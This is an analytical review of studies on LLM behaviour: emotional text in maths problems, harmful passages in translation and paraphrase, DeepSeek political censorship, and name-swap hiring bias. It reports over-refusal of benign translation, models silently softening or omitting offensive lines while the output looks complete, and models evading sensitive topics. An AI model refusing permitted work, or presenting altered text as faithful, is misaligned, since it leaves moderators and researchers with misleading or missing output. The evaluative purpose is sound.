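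Llama's improvement on GSM8K is more surprising. It solved only 44% of the plain problems, while the same model solved 84% in tests by Dokme and colleagues. EMOFACT asked for a bare number in a fixed format, so Llama may often have answered without working, and the extra sentence may have prompted it to write some. All four emotions raised its score by similar amounts, 9 to 12 points, which suggests a neutral sentence might have done the same, but Shi and colleagues did not test one. DeepSeek lost 4 to 7 points on the same problems, depending on the emotion, and the four fine-tuned models lost 2 to 5 on average.

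The type of emotion mattered more for medical reasoning. Llama lost 18 points with desperate sentences, 17 with angry ones and 14 with sad ones, but only 4 with happy ones. DeepSeek lost 9 with sad sentences, 7 with desperate ones and 3 with angry or happy ones. The small effect of happy sentences agrees with the small effect of joy in the rewritten problems.

These results don't show that inserting a sentence affects accuracy less than rewriting the whole problem. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K is the only model and dataset pair tested both ways. It lost 5.5 points from rewriting and gained 11 from insertion, but its starting accuracy differed by 40 points between the two tests. Insertion lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 6 points, about as much as rewriting did for many open models.

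### Irrelevant text without emotion

Irrelevant text can reduce accuracy even when it is not emotional. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a problem together with a random document, a random chat history, or a passage another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed any added text that turned out to be useful.

The summary figures, which show falls of up to 80%, are harmonic means over 11 datasets, so a single very low score can pull them down. The 80% fall was for a small Llama model whose score on one customer-service task dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell by about 45%.

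Two of the datasets, AIME25 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), have fixed answers that don't depend on any documents. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models, calculated from their individual scores.

| Added text | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| Random document | 62.6% | 57.7% |
| Random chat history | 63.3% | 61.2% |
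| Related but useless passage | 59.4% | 62.3% |

These two datasets give little support for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that related passages do the most damage for most models. On GPQA, random documents did more harm than related passages. On AIME25, related passages look worse only because of DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. Related passages did far more damage when the task was to find an answer in documents, where it makes more sense to treat such passages as evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 33% on one such dataset.

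A separate analysis supports some role for similarity. When Lee and colleagues grouped the added texts by how closely they resembled the question, the models were less accurate and reasoned at greater length with the texts that resembled it more. Longer added texts did not lead to longer responses, so input length alone does not explain the extra reasoning.

Some of the losses may come from models failing to answer. With a random document, the small Llama model scored 17.4% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no valid choice. This is a different failure from being drawn to a wrong answer.

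Adding random documents lowered these models' scores by 10 to 12 points on average, more than most emotional versions did in the *TEMPER* tests. The documents were much longer than an emotional sentence and the problems were harder, so the drops are not directly comparable. But the results show that a drop after adding emotional text is not, on its own, evidence that emotion caused it.

### Separating emotion from extra text

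An experimenter could test inserted sentences and rewritten problems on the same problems and models, with a neutral control for each. "I am sitting at the kitchen table on a Tuesday afternoon" could be the control for inserting "I am so frightened of failing that I can hardly breathe." The control for an emotional rewrite would be a neutral one, written by the same model, that changes the wording as much. Comparing the two effects would show whether emotion harms performance more in a rewritten problem than in an inserted sentence.

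Tests of recent models would need harder problems and more of them. If an emotional version and its control give different results on 10% of problems, a test needs about 2,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a net accuracy loss of 2 percentage points at the usual 0.05 threshold. That is five times the number of GSM8K problems in the *TEMPER* tests.

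## Harmful or offensive passages in translation, summary and paraphrase tasks

In the arithmetic tests, a model could ignore the emotional text and still get the right answer. In translation, an insult or threat is part of the source text, so the model can't ignore it and still translate the whole document. It can translate the passage faithfully, soften it, leave it out and translate the rest, or refuse the whole task.

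Suppose a user asks for French translations of the lift report, including the line that calls the caretaker a lazy fool. The table gives invented counts for 100 translations.

| What the model does with the line | Responses | Counts as a refusal | Counts as offensive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it through | 40 | No | Yes |
| Softens it | 30 | No | Depends how mild it is |
| Leaves it out | 25 | No | No |
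| Refuses the task | 5 | Yes | No |

A study that counts only refusals would report a 5% refusal rate and treat the other 95 responses as ordinary translations, though 55 of them changed or dropped the line. Counting only offensive output groups omissions, and perhaps the softened versions, with refusals, so a model that rarely refuses can look cautious.

Answers labelled non-harmful can include plain failures as well as refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from small models that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

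Refusals can also go uncounted. During the development of a safety classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a model asked to translate harmful text refused in Swahili, and a detector that searched for English phrases missed the refusal. Finer scales help only partly. The five-step scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a level for partial refusals, but this level doesn't distinguish between hedging, missing details and safe alternatives.

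### Harmful text in nine ordinary tasks

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories that cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. An uncensored model wrote five answers to each harmful question, and the researchers kept those that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged as harmful. The passages are therefore less varied than 1,357 independently written ones would be. In a check on 184 real forum posts, synthetic rewrites gave similar results to the originals.

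Each model performed nine tasks on every passage, producing 12,213 responses per model. Chu and colleagues call the tasks harmless because the instructions break no rule by themselves. The Moderation API labelled each response as harmful or not.

They use two counting measures. Let $h_{k,t}$ be 1 if the response to passage $k$ under task $t$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The harmful response number per knowledge piece (K-HRN) counts the tasks that produced a harmful response to one passage, and the harmful response rate per task (T-HRR) is the share of passages that produced one under a given task:

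$$\text{K-HRN}_k=\sum_{t=1}^{9}h_{k,t},\qquad \text{T-HRR}_t=\frac{1}{1357}\sum_{k=1}^{1357}h_{k,t}$$

| Model | Average harmful responses per passage, out of nine |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 3.942 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 3.868 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 |
| Gemma (7B) | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.178 |

By these definitions, a model's average K-HRN should be nine times its average T-HRR. That holds for Qwen3, but Llama 3's reported T-HRR of 0.043 implies 0.39 harmful responses per passage, not the reported 0.178. Llama 3 has the lowest score with either figure.

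GPT-5.2, from December 2025, produced more harmful responses than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, and Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer. But OpenAI may have deliberately trained GPT-5.2 to refuse fewer requests of this kind, and the scores can't distinguish that from an unintended lapse.

| Task | Share of passages with a harmful response, averaged over models |
|---|---|
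| Translate into Chinese | 0.512 |
| Summarise | 0.400 |
| Explain with examples | 0.352 |
| Write a story | 0.325 |
| Polish | 0.319 |
| Extend | 0.268 |
| Suggest ways to spread the content | 0.145 |
| Write posts in the same style | 0.095 |
| Write posts on the same topic | 0.071 |

The last two tasks are to write posts about an invented ethnic group. If the passage is hateful, this amounts to a request for new hate speech, so "harmless" is too favourable a description.

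Translation has the highest rate, but models did not necessarily refuse to translate less often than they refused to summarise. A translation reproduces the whole passage, while a summary can describe it in calmer words that don't trigger the classifier. One response in the study reported that the passage contained racist slurs, listed them with letters blanked out and advised against using them. The human annotators and the classifier both labelled this response harmless, although the model had neither refused nor reproduced the passage. Elsewhere, models declined to translate the original and offered "a more polite version" that was still harmful.

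In a further test, Chu and colleagues asked models to translate a text with one hateful passage among four harmless ones. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful translations when the hateful passage was in the middle, and a manual check showed that they had skipped it rather than refused. Llama 3, by contrast, had its highest rate of harmful translations, 0.800, when the passage was in the middle.

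### Asking for a safety check first

Chu and colleagues also tested whether models would stop translating harmful passages if the prompt told them to check the material first. They gave six of the models the 94 passages in the hate category, and human annotators labelled the responses. With the check, the rate of harmful responses was below 0.05 for five models. The sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, translated all 94 passages under the normal prompt and 26 with the check. Telling the models to skip any safety check made little difference, except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 0.234.

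Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful content from harmless content but don't always use this ability. The evidence for the ability is incomplete because all 94 passages were harmful, so a model that refused everything after a safety check would have scored perfectly. The researchers would need to run the same prompt on harmless passages to rule that out.

The safety prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, which the normal prompt lacked. A better comparison prompt would include that instruction and a check for something irrelevant, such as spelling. Hate also had the fewest harmful responses of any category in the main experiment, at 0.883 out of nine compared with 4.813 for graphic violence, so a safety check might work less well on the other nine categories.

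### Milder paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) measured how much GPT-4o-mini softens offensive language when it paraphrases. They collected 599 expressions, including racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 web sentences that contained them. They had the July 2024 version of the model paraphrase each sentence three times. The prompt asked only for a paraphrase, with no instruction about tone.

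The model refused directly in 232 of 70,041 cases, or 0.3%. A study of refusals would have found almost nothing to report.

Ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics then classified a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. The classes were formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). For originals in class $c$, the shift $\Delta_c$ is the average class of the paraphrases minus $c$, so a negative shift means the paraphrases were milder than the originals on average.

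| Class of original | Paraphrases in the same class | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Of the taboo sentences, 51.6% became informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. In one example, the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual" but kept the sentence's question.

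Some of this movement could come from inconsistent labelling. A taboo sentence has no higher class to move to, so any disagreement about its paraphrase can only lower the average. But if inconsistency explained all of the movement, as many sentences should move up as down between any two classes. Bowker's test, which checks for this symmetry, gave a p-value below 0.0001. This supports the direction of the shift well, though its size is probably somewhat exaggerated. Comparing two annotators' labels for the same original would show by how much.

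Paraphrasing may also make language more formal in general. Informal sentences moved down by 0.38 even though none were offensive by the study's definition. To separate formality from offence, the experimenter could paraphrase sentences that contain equally casual but harmless slang.

A different instruction would also help, because "paraphrase" leaves unclear whether to preserve an insult, and GPT-4o-mini may have treated the tone as optional. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how models label online comments, used a paraphrase prompt with an instruction to keep the "level of politeness or rudeness exactly as they are". If GPT-4o-mini kept the slurs under that prompt, the softening would be a default that a user can turn off.

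The results also depend on the judge, and an automated study could easily miss much of the softening or overstate it. When Ferrara and colleagues had six small open models classify the same sentences, the estimated shift for taboo sentences ranged from −0.60 to −2.33, and no model matched the experts' labels more than 52% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini is more than two years old, and the evidence on newer models comes from other tasks. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that several translation systems, including Gemma 3 27B, reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. But its test is designed to detect toxicity that a system adds, so it could miss softening. In the retelling chains described earlier, Gemini 3.0 Flash turned most versions of an insult-filled post into hopeful ones, which suggests that newer models still soften offensive language when they are free to rewrite.

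### Stop, or translate faithfully?

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it encounters harmful material, as a conscientious person would. They say the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as text on weapons production. They also mention a man whom a US court convicted of supporting al-Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos. By this standard, Llama 3's score of 0.178 is the best result in the study.

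Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) take nearly the opposite position in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They define over-refusal as refusing a benign task, however harmful the text it contains. They class translation as benign, so they count a refusal to translate harmful text as an error, whereas Chu and colleagues would count it as a success.

The case for faithful output depends on who needs the text. Moderators may have to translate a post before they can judge it, and *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta, calls refusal a key risk because untranslated posts can go unchecked. Researchers can also lose data. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models refused to edit some social media posts, and the researchers excluded those cases from their analysis. This keeps refusal messages out of the results but also removes the posts most likely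 to provoke them. Testimony can lose important material too, as in the life-story summary that left out a woman's account of abuse.

Softening may be worse than refusal for these users. A moderator who receives a refusal knows the translation is missing and can look for another translator, but has no reason to check a polite translation of a threat, because it looks complete.

The two views are closer than their definitions suggest. Chu and colleagues accept that refusal could be excessive when a text merely explains a discriminatory term. Maskey and colleagues accept that a model may reasonably refuse to continue a harmful text or reply to it, because the new output could repeat the harm. They disagree about tasks such as translation, where the output is harmful only because the input was. A single rule for all such tasks is hard to defend, because translating weapon-making instructions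 gives new readers a capability, while translating an insult for a moderator mainly tells the moderator what someone wrote.

### How often models refuse

Refusal rates vary widely with the task and the material. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in milder language, a change that GPT-4o-mini made unprompted. They counted responses that completed the task but added moral advice as refusals, so their rates include more than outright refusals. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), by contrast, a safety filter blocked only 10 of 17,495 translations into standard English.

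| Source | Task | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | Make hate speech milder | 2.7–32.5%, by model and dataset |
| Maskey and colleagues | Translate (49 prompts) | 36.7% |
| Maskey and colleagues | Identify keywords (645 prompts) | 24.0% |
| Maskey and colleagues | Shuffle the words (186 prompts) | 0.5% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Paraphrase sentences with slurs and slang | 0.3% |
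| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Translate dialect | 0.06% |

The rates from Maskey and colleagues are for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that did best in the March 2026 study. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) also found that it refused some requests to translate ordinary user-generated text. Llama 3's low harmful rate may therefore come partly from refusing too readily. The gap between the rates for translating and shuffling words suggests that the task matters as well as the text, but the sets of prompts differed in size and probably in content, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

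Im and colleagues found that refusals also depended on the target of the hate speech. Texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refused texts as in the full datasets, while texts about gender and sex were 0.81 times as common. The models refused texts more often when they were more toxic, so the difference may arise simply because the hate speech about nationality was harsher. Changing only the group named in each sentence would test whether the target itself affects refusals.

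Current models still refuse safe requests in some tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older set of safe questions that contain alarming words. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of safe prompts, the rates were 15.2% to 45.2%. These tests measure responses to suspicious-looking requests, so they don't show how often the same models would refuse to translate an offensive document.

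A refusal may come from a separate filter run by the provider rather than from the model. On a third set, OR-Bench-Hard, such a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. A tester who counts both as refusals measures how often the whole service refuses, as a user would experience it, but can't attribute that rate to the model alone.

### The missing control passages

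In their main experiments, Chu et al., Ferrara et al. and Im et al. did not pair each offensive passage with an inoffensive version stating the same facts, so their results can't separate the effect of the offensiveness from the effect of the facts. The study of nine harmless tasks also needs unrelated harmless passages of the same length, to show how often each model fails at the task even when the content is harmless. This matters most for the small models translating into Chinese, because unusable output would count as safe.

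A fuller experiment would give a model the offensive and inoffensive versions of each passage, once with a plain request to translate and once with an instruction to preserve the tone exactly. Bilingual readers would then assign each response to one of the four outcomes or to a fifth category for failures. By the earlier formula, about 105 passages per version would be enough to detect a difference between softening rates of 60% and 40%. If a passage was omitted, a direct question and a longer output, as in the lift example, would help to show whether the model had suppressed it.

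The experimenter could also add a line stating the reader's purpose, such as reviewing reported posts, and compare its effect with that of an equally long but irrelevant line. If stating the purpose made the model translate insults faithfully but did not change how it handled weapon-making instructions, the model would be drawing roughly the distinction that the two sides of the dispute leave open.

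## Politically sensitive topics in DeepSeek

When a model leaves something out of its answer, an experimenter normally needs follow-up tests to learn whether the model had registered it. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, makes this easier because it displays its chain of thought before its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for terms that appeared in R1's reasoning but not in its answers on 646 politically sensitive topics.

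### Topics from censored articles

The topics came from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. The prompt, in Chinese, was "Please comment on this social issue in China", followed by the topic. Qiu and colleagues sent the prompts through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

They defined two types of censorship. In a hard refusal, R1 returns neither reasoning nor an answer, only an error message or a blank. In semantic divergence, the reasoning is on topic but the answer is irrelevant and contains none of the prompt's key terms. To find divergences, software split each topic into words and calculated

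$$\text{relevance}=\frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}}\times100$$

For the topic "court corruption case", the score is 33 if the reasoning contains all three words and the answer contains only "court". A score of 0 counted as divergence.

| Outcome | Sensitive topics (646) | Non-sensitive topics (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 12 (1.9%) | 0 |
| Semantic divergence | 72 (11.1%) | 0 |

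The most affected topic groups were the legal system and citizens' grievances, politics and ideology, and historical issues. About a quarter of the historical topics were affected, but that is only about five of 19. No technology or environment topics were affected. Answers diverged more often on specific events than on general issues, and most of the diverging answers concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

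### What the reasoning adds

Asking a model directly about missing material gives it a hint, as in the lift example. R1's reasoning is part of the same response as its answer, so it can show without a hint that the model had processed the material. If the reasoning discusses a protest and the answer discusses economic growth instead, the model did not miss the protest or run out of space, since the prompt set no length limit. The reasoning may not accurately describe how R1 reached its answer, but this check only requires it to contain the material.

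However, the key terms came from the prompt. A model that begins by restating the request will include them all in its reasoning, even if it has no information about the topic. A fact missing from the prompt, such as a date or a death toll, would be better evidence if it appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Qiu and colleagues tried to capture such content by constructing an "expected" answer. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "government" were often missing from R1's answers, and the researchers conclude that R1 suppresses language about accountability.

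The most common missing words make this conclusion doubtful. "Review" or "comment" came first, followed by "dimension", with "objective" and "suggestion" also near the top. These are words for assessing a piece of writing. V3 received the reasoning without the original question, so it may often have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering.

### Longer text contains more keywords

Reasoning is usually longer than the answer, so it will tend to contain more of the topic's words even when the model withholds nothing. A baseline of non-sensitive topics can show how large this ordinary difference is, but the audit's baseline has only 20 topics. If the true rate of divergence for non-sensitive topics were also 11.1%, a sample of 20 would contain no divergent cases about 9% of the time.

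Across the full range of relevance scores, which is more informative, the non-sensitive topics scored higher (p = 0.029 for general issues and p = 0.001 for events). Length therefore can't explain the whole gap unless R1's reasoning was also longer relative to its answers on the sensitive topics.

However, the baseline differs from the sensitive topics in other ways. It includes the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics and "Florida Man", and its prompt leaves out "in China". An answer about the physics prize will almost certainly include "prize", while an answer about judges who take bribes may contain none of the words in "court corruption case". A better control would use uncensored Chinese topics of the same kinds, with the same prompt and several responses per topic.

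The keyword count can also miss suppression. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 evaded but three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer that was positive about China in 97.3% of cases and refused in the rest. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. That answer mentions Taiwan repeatedly, so a keyword count would treat it as on topic.

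Both kinds of evasion also came with empty reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) likewise found empty reasoning in 96% of R1's refusals. Comparing the reasoning with the answer therefore can't detect suppression in these cases.

The different definitions may partly explain why the two studies found such different rates. Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, also from China Digital Times. R1 evaded more than 90% of the questions in 86 categories, whereas the audit by Qiu and colleagues classed only 13% of topics as censored. But the definitions can't explain the whole difference, because the audit found topic words in R1's reasoning for every topic without a hard refusal. The prompts' wording or the way the researchers accessed R1 may also have mattered.

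### Training, a filter or ignorance

An evasive response can have at least three causes. DeepSeek may have trained the model to avoid the topic, the provider may run a separate filter that blocks or replaces the response, or the model may not have learned the facts. Some comparisons help distinguish these causes.

| Test | Trained to evade | Provider's filter | Lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
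| Run a downloaded copy of the same model | Still evades | Answers | Still fails |
| Ask in a language with more text on the subject | Usually still evades | Depends on the languages it covers | More likely to answer |
| Ask a harmless question that needs the same fact | Often answers | Often answers | Still fails |

Giving other models the same prompts shows whether the questions are answerable and whether the evasion is limited to one developer's models. This comparison alone can't identify the source of the evasion, because any of the three possible sources could make one model differ from the rest.

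*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on company reports and provides clear evidence of a filter. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused to answer 20 questions sent through Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 when the identical requests went through another company's service. Six of the questions concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

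In the same study, three DeepSeek models each refused the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. DeepSeek's API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Four of the 12 hard refusals in the 2025 audit had the same error message, so they probably came from a filter too. The other eight were blank, so their source is unclear.

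A filter can't explain all of the evasion, because Naseh and colleagues found that it persisted in the version of R1 that users can download and run themselves. They also showed that such behaviour requires little training. After they added 30 stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, a small Qwen model evaded 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan. However, the behaviour does not necessarily pass to related models. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs each evaded at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts.

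It is harder to rule out that a model doesn't know the answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When prompted in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A model might make this error because censorship had removed information about him from its training data.

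If gaps in Chinese training text were the main cause, models should do much better in English. Pan and Xu found that refusals were more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports almost equal refusal rates for DeepSeek on sensitive Chinese topics, 31.4% in English and 30.5% in Chinese. This is evidence that DeepSeek does not refuse because it lacks facts that are scarce only in Chinese text, but a developer could have removed the same material from the English training data too.

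The gap between Chinese and other models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap on the sensitive ones. The Chinese models may still not know the censored facts, which are harder to find in Chinese text than the less sensitive facts.

Modified copies of R1 provide better evidence of whether it already knows the answers to sensitive questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how researchers removed the parts of the model most associated with censorship, and the model then answered such questions without refusing. Removing parts of a model can't teach it new facts, so if those answers were accurate, R1 already had the knowledge. Retraining R1 on factual answers also reduced refusals, but the retraining could have taught it facts it lacked.

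### Inferring a policy from other models' answers

For a closed model, outsiders can't run a copy without the provider's filter. They can still compare its answers with those of other models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, use such comparisons to look for undisclosed policies that serve a provider's own interests. The first of their two methods compares embeddings of the answers. For question $q_i$, the deviation of model $M_j$ is its average distance from the other $K-1$ models:

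$$\delta(q_i,M_j)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\text{cos-dist}\left(e_i^{(j)},e_i^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $e_i^{(j)}$ is the embedding of model $M_j$'s answer, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity used earlier. The model's overall score is the average of $\delta$ over the questions. Suppose a model's answer is 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 away from three others, which are about 0.11 away from one another. Its deviation is 0.32, while each of theirs is about 0.18, even though their averages include their distance from the outlier. A t-test, which compares two averages relative to the variation between questions, then checks whether the model deviates significantly more than its peers.

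A large distance does not show how the answers differ, so a second method has another language model score each answer for evasiveness, refusal and slant. If $s_i^{(T)}$ is the score of the model under investigation,

$$d_i=s_i^{(T)}-\operatorname{median}_{k\neq T}s_i^{(k)},\qquad D_T=\operatorname{median}_i\,d_i$$

Using the median avoids treating the scale points as equally spaced, but it can hide a policy that affects only some questions. If a model evaded 40% of the questions and scored the same as its peers on the rest, $D_T$ would be zero.

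Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight models, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 hosted by Amazon. Of the two R1 versions, only DeepSeek's deviated significantly. Neither deviated on 100 questions about sensitive US issues, so a general difference in style probably doesn't explain the result. In a similar test with 50 questions about Meta, Meta's chatbot deviated but the open version of its Llama 4 model did not.

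The contrast between the two versions of R1 suggests that DeepSeek's service causes the deviation, but this is hard to reconcile with evidence that the downloadable version also evades these topics. Amazon's settings or the choice of questions might explain the conflict. Running both studies' questions on the same local copy would help settle it.

Most of the eight comparison models came from Western companies, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different set could give different results. If most had come from China, a frank answer about Tiananmen could be the outlier. The method can find a difference that needs explaining, but it can't show whether the provider intended it or which answer is more accurate.

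### Changing only the place

A closer control changes only the country in the request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models this way, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the term for the government and the names of two cities. The city pairs were Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, and the invented Kingsport and Fairhaven.

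The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Ignorance is unlikely to explain this, because the task was the same in every version and needed little knowledge of censored events. These models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. In Chinese, they more often deflected the request instead of refusing it, so counting only refusals would understate the effect. But Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so their rates don't distinguish refusals caused by a filter from those caused by training.

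A broader comparison in the same study was inconclusive. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and US models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. With only four models in each group, about a quarter of the possible ways to regroup the eight models gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243).

DeepSeek's newer V4 models show a similar sensitivity to China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting various claims. When the claims were factually grounded and critical of China, every Chinese-developed model except GLM 5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than it did for matched harmless claims. The researchers accessed all the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so they could not tell how much of the drop came from filters.

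Models from other countries also treat domestic politics differently. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about political figures born in Russia. Google's Gemini, tested through its public interface, refused most often about figures from the United States and other developed countries. Some refusals across the study cited a lack of knowledge about the person, so the refusal rates partly reflect ignorance.

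Models also differ when they do answer. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compares how positively 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. The results varied between models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West, and US models differed among themselves on progressive values. These differences could come from training data alone, without any policy on particular people. For refusals, the requests that name Washington and Atlanta are a more controlled test of whether US models are more cautious about their own country.

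## Names on résumés and prices on product pages

Swapping the name on a résumé tests whether a model treats two groups of people differently, just as replacing Beijing with Washington in a request tests whether it treats two places differently. Economists have already run the résumé experiment on human employers, which provides a baseline that most tests of language models lack.

### One résumé, two names

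In a paired-résumé audit, the experimenter writes two applications that differ only in the candidate's name. US studies usually choose from lists of names distinctive of Black or White Americans, called Black-coded and White-coded names. The callback gap is the percentage of pairs in which only the White-coded candidate gets a callback, minus the percentage in which only the Black-coded candidate does. The accuracy loss in the arithmetic tests was the same kind of difference.

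In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with White-coded names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-coded names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for Black-coded names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the same design with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models act as employers. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, giving 24,024 pairs per model. They presented one candidate per prompt and asked for a one-word answer on whether to offer a phone interview. In a separate comparison, they paired men's names with women's. The table shows half of the models. A positive gap favours White-coded or men's names, and the last column is the share of Black–White pairs in which the two candidates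 got different answers.

| Model | Release | Callback rate | Race gap | Gender gap | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
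| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Seven models favoured Black-coded names by a margin that remained significant after correction for testing 14 models, and the other six showed no reliable race gap. Ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, although one of those gaps was not significant after the correction.

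Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. The relative size of the gap, however, depends on whether it is measured by callbacks or rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo approved nearly everyone, so White-coded candidates were only about 2% more likely to get a callback than Black-coded ones, compared with 50% in the original experiment. But because it rejected so few candidates, the same gap meant that it rejected Black-coded candidates about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

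The paper describes the change as a reversal between generations of models and suggests that newer training methods caused it, but its older generation is a single model. Models released close together also differ a lot. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none.

Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated, and take this as a sign of a common cause. In their published figures, the correlation is only about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is −0.07, so among the newer models the size of one gap does not predict the size of the other.

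### When the averages match

GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. It chose the White-coded candidate in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black-coded candidate in 1,421, so the overall race gap is close to zero. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race. Any change of name might change a borderline decision, and even a model set to choose its most probable token can vary slightly between runs. Swapping one White-coded name for another would show how often decisions change when the race suggested by the name stays the same.

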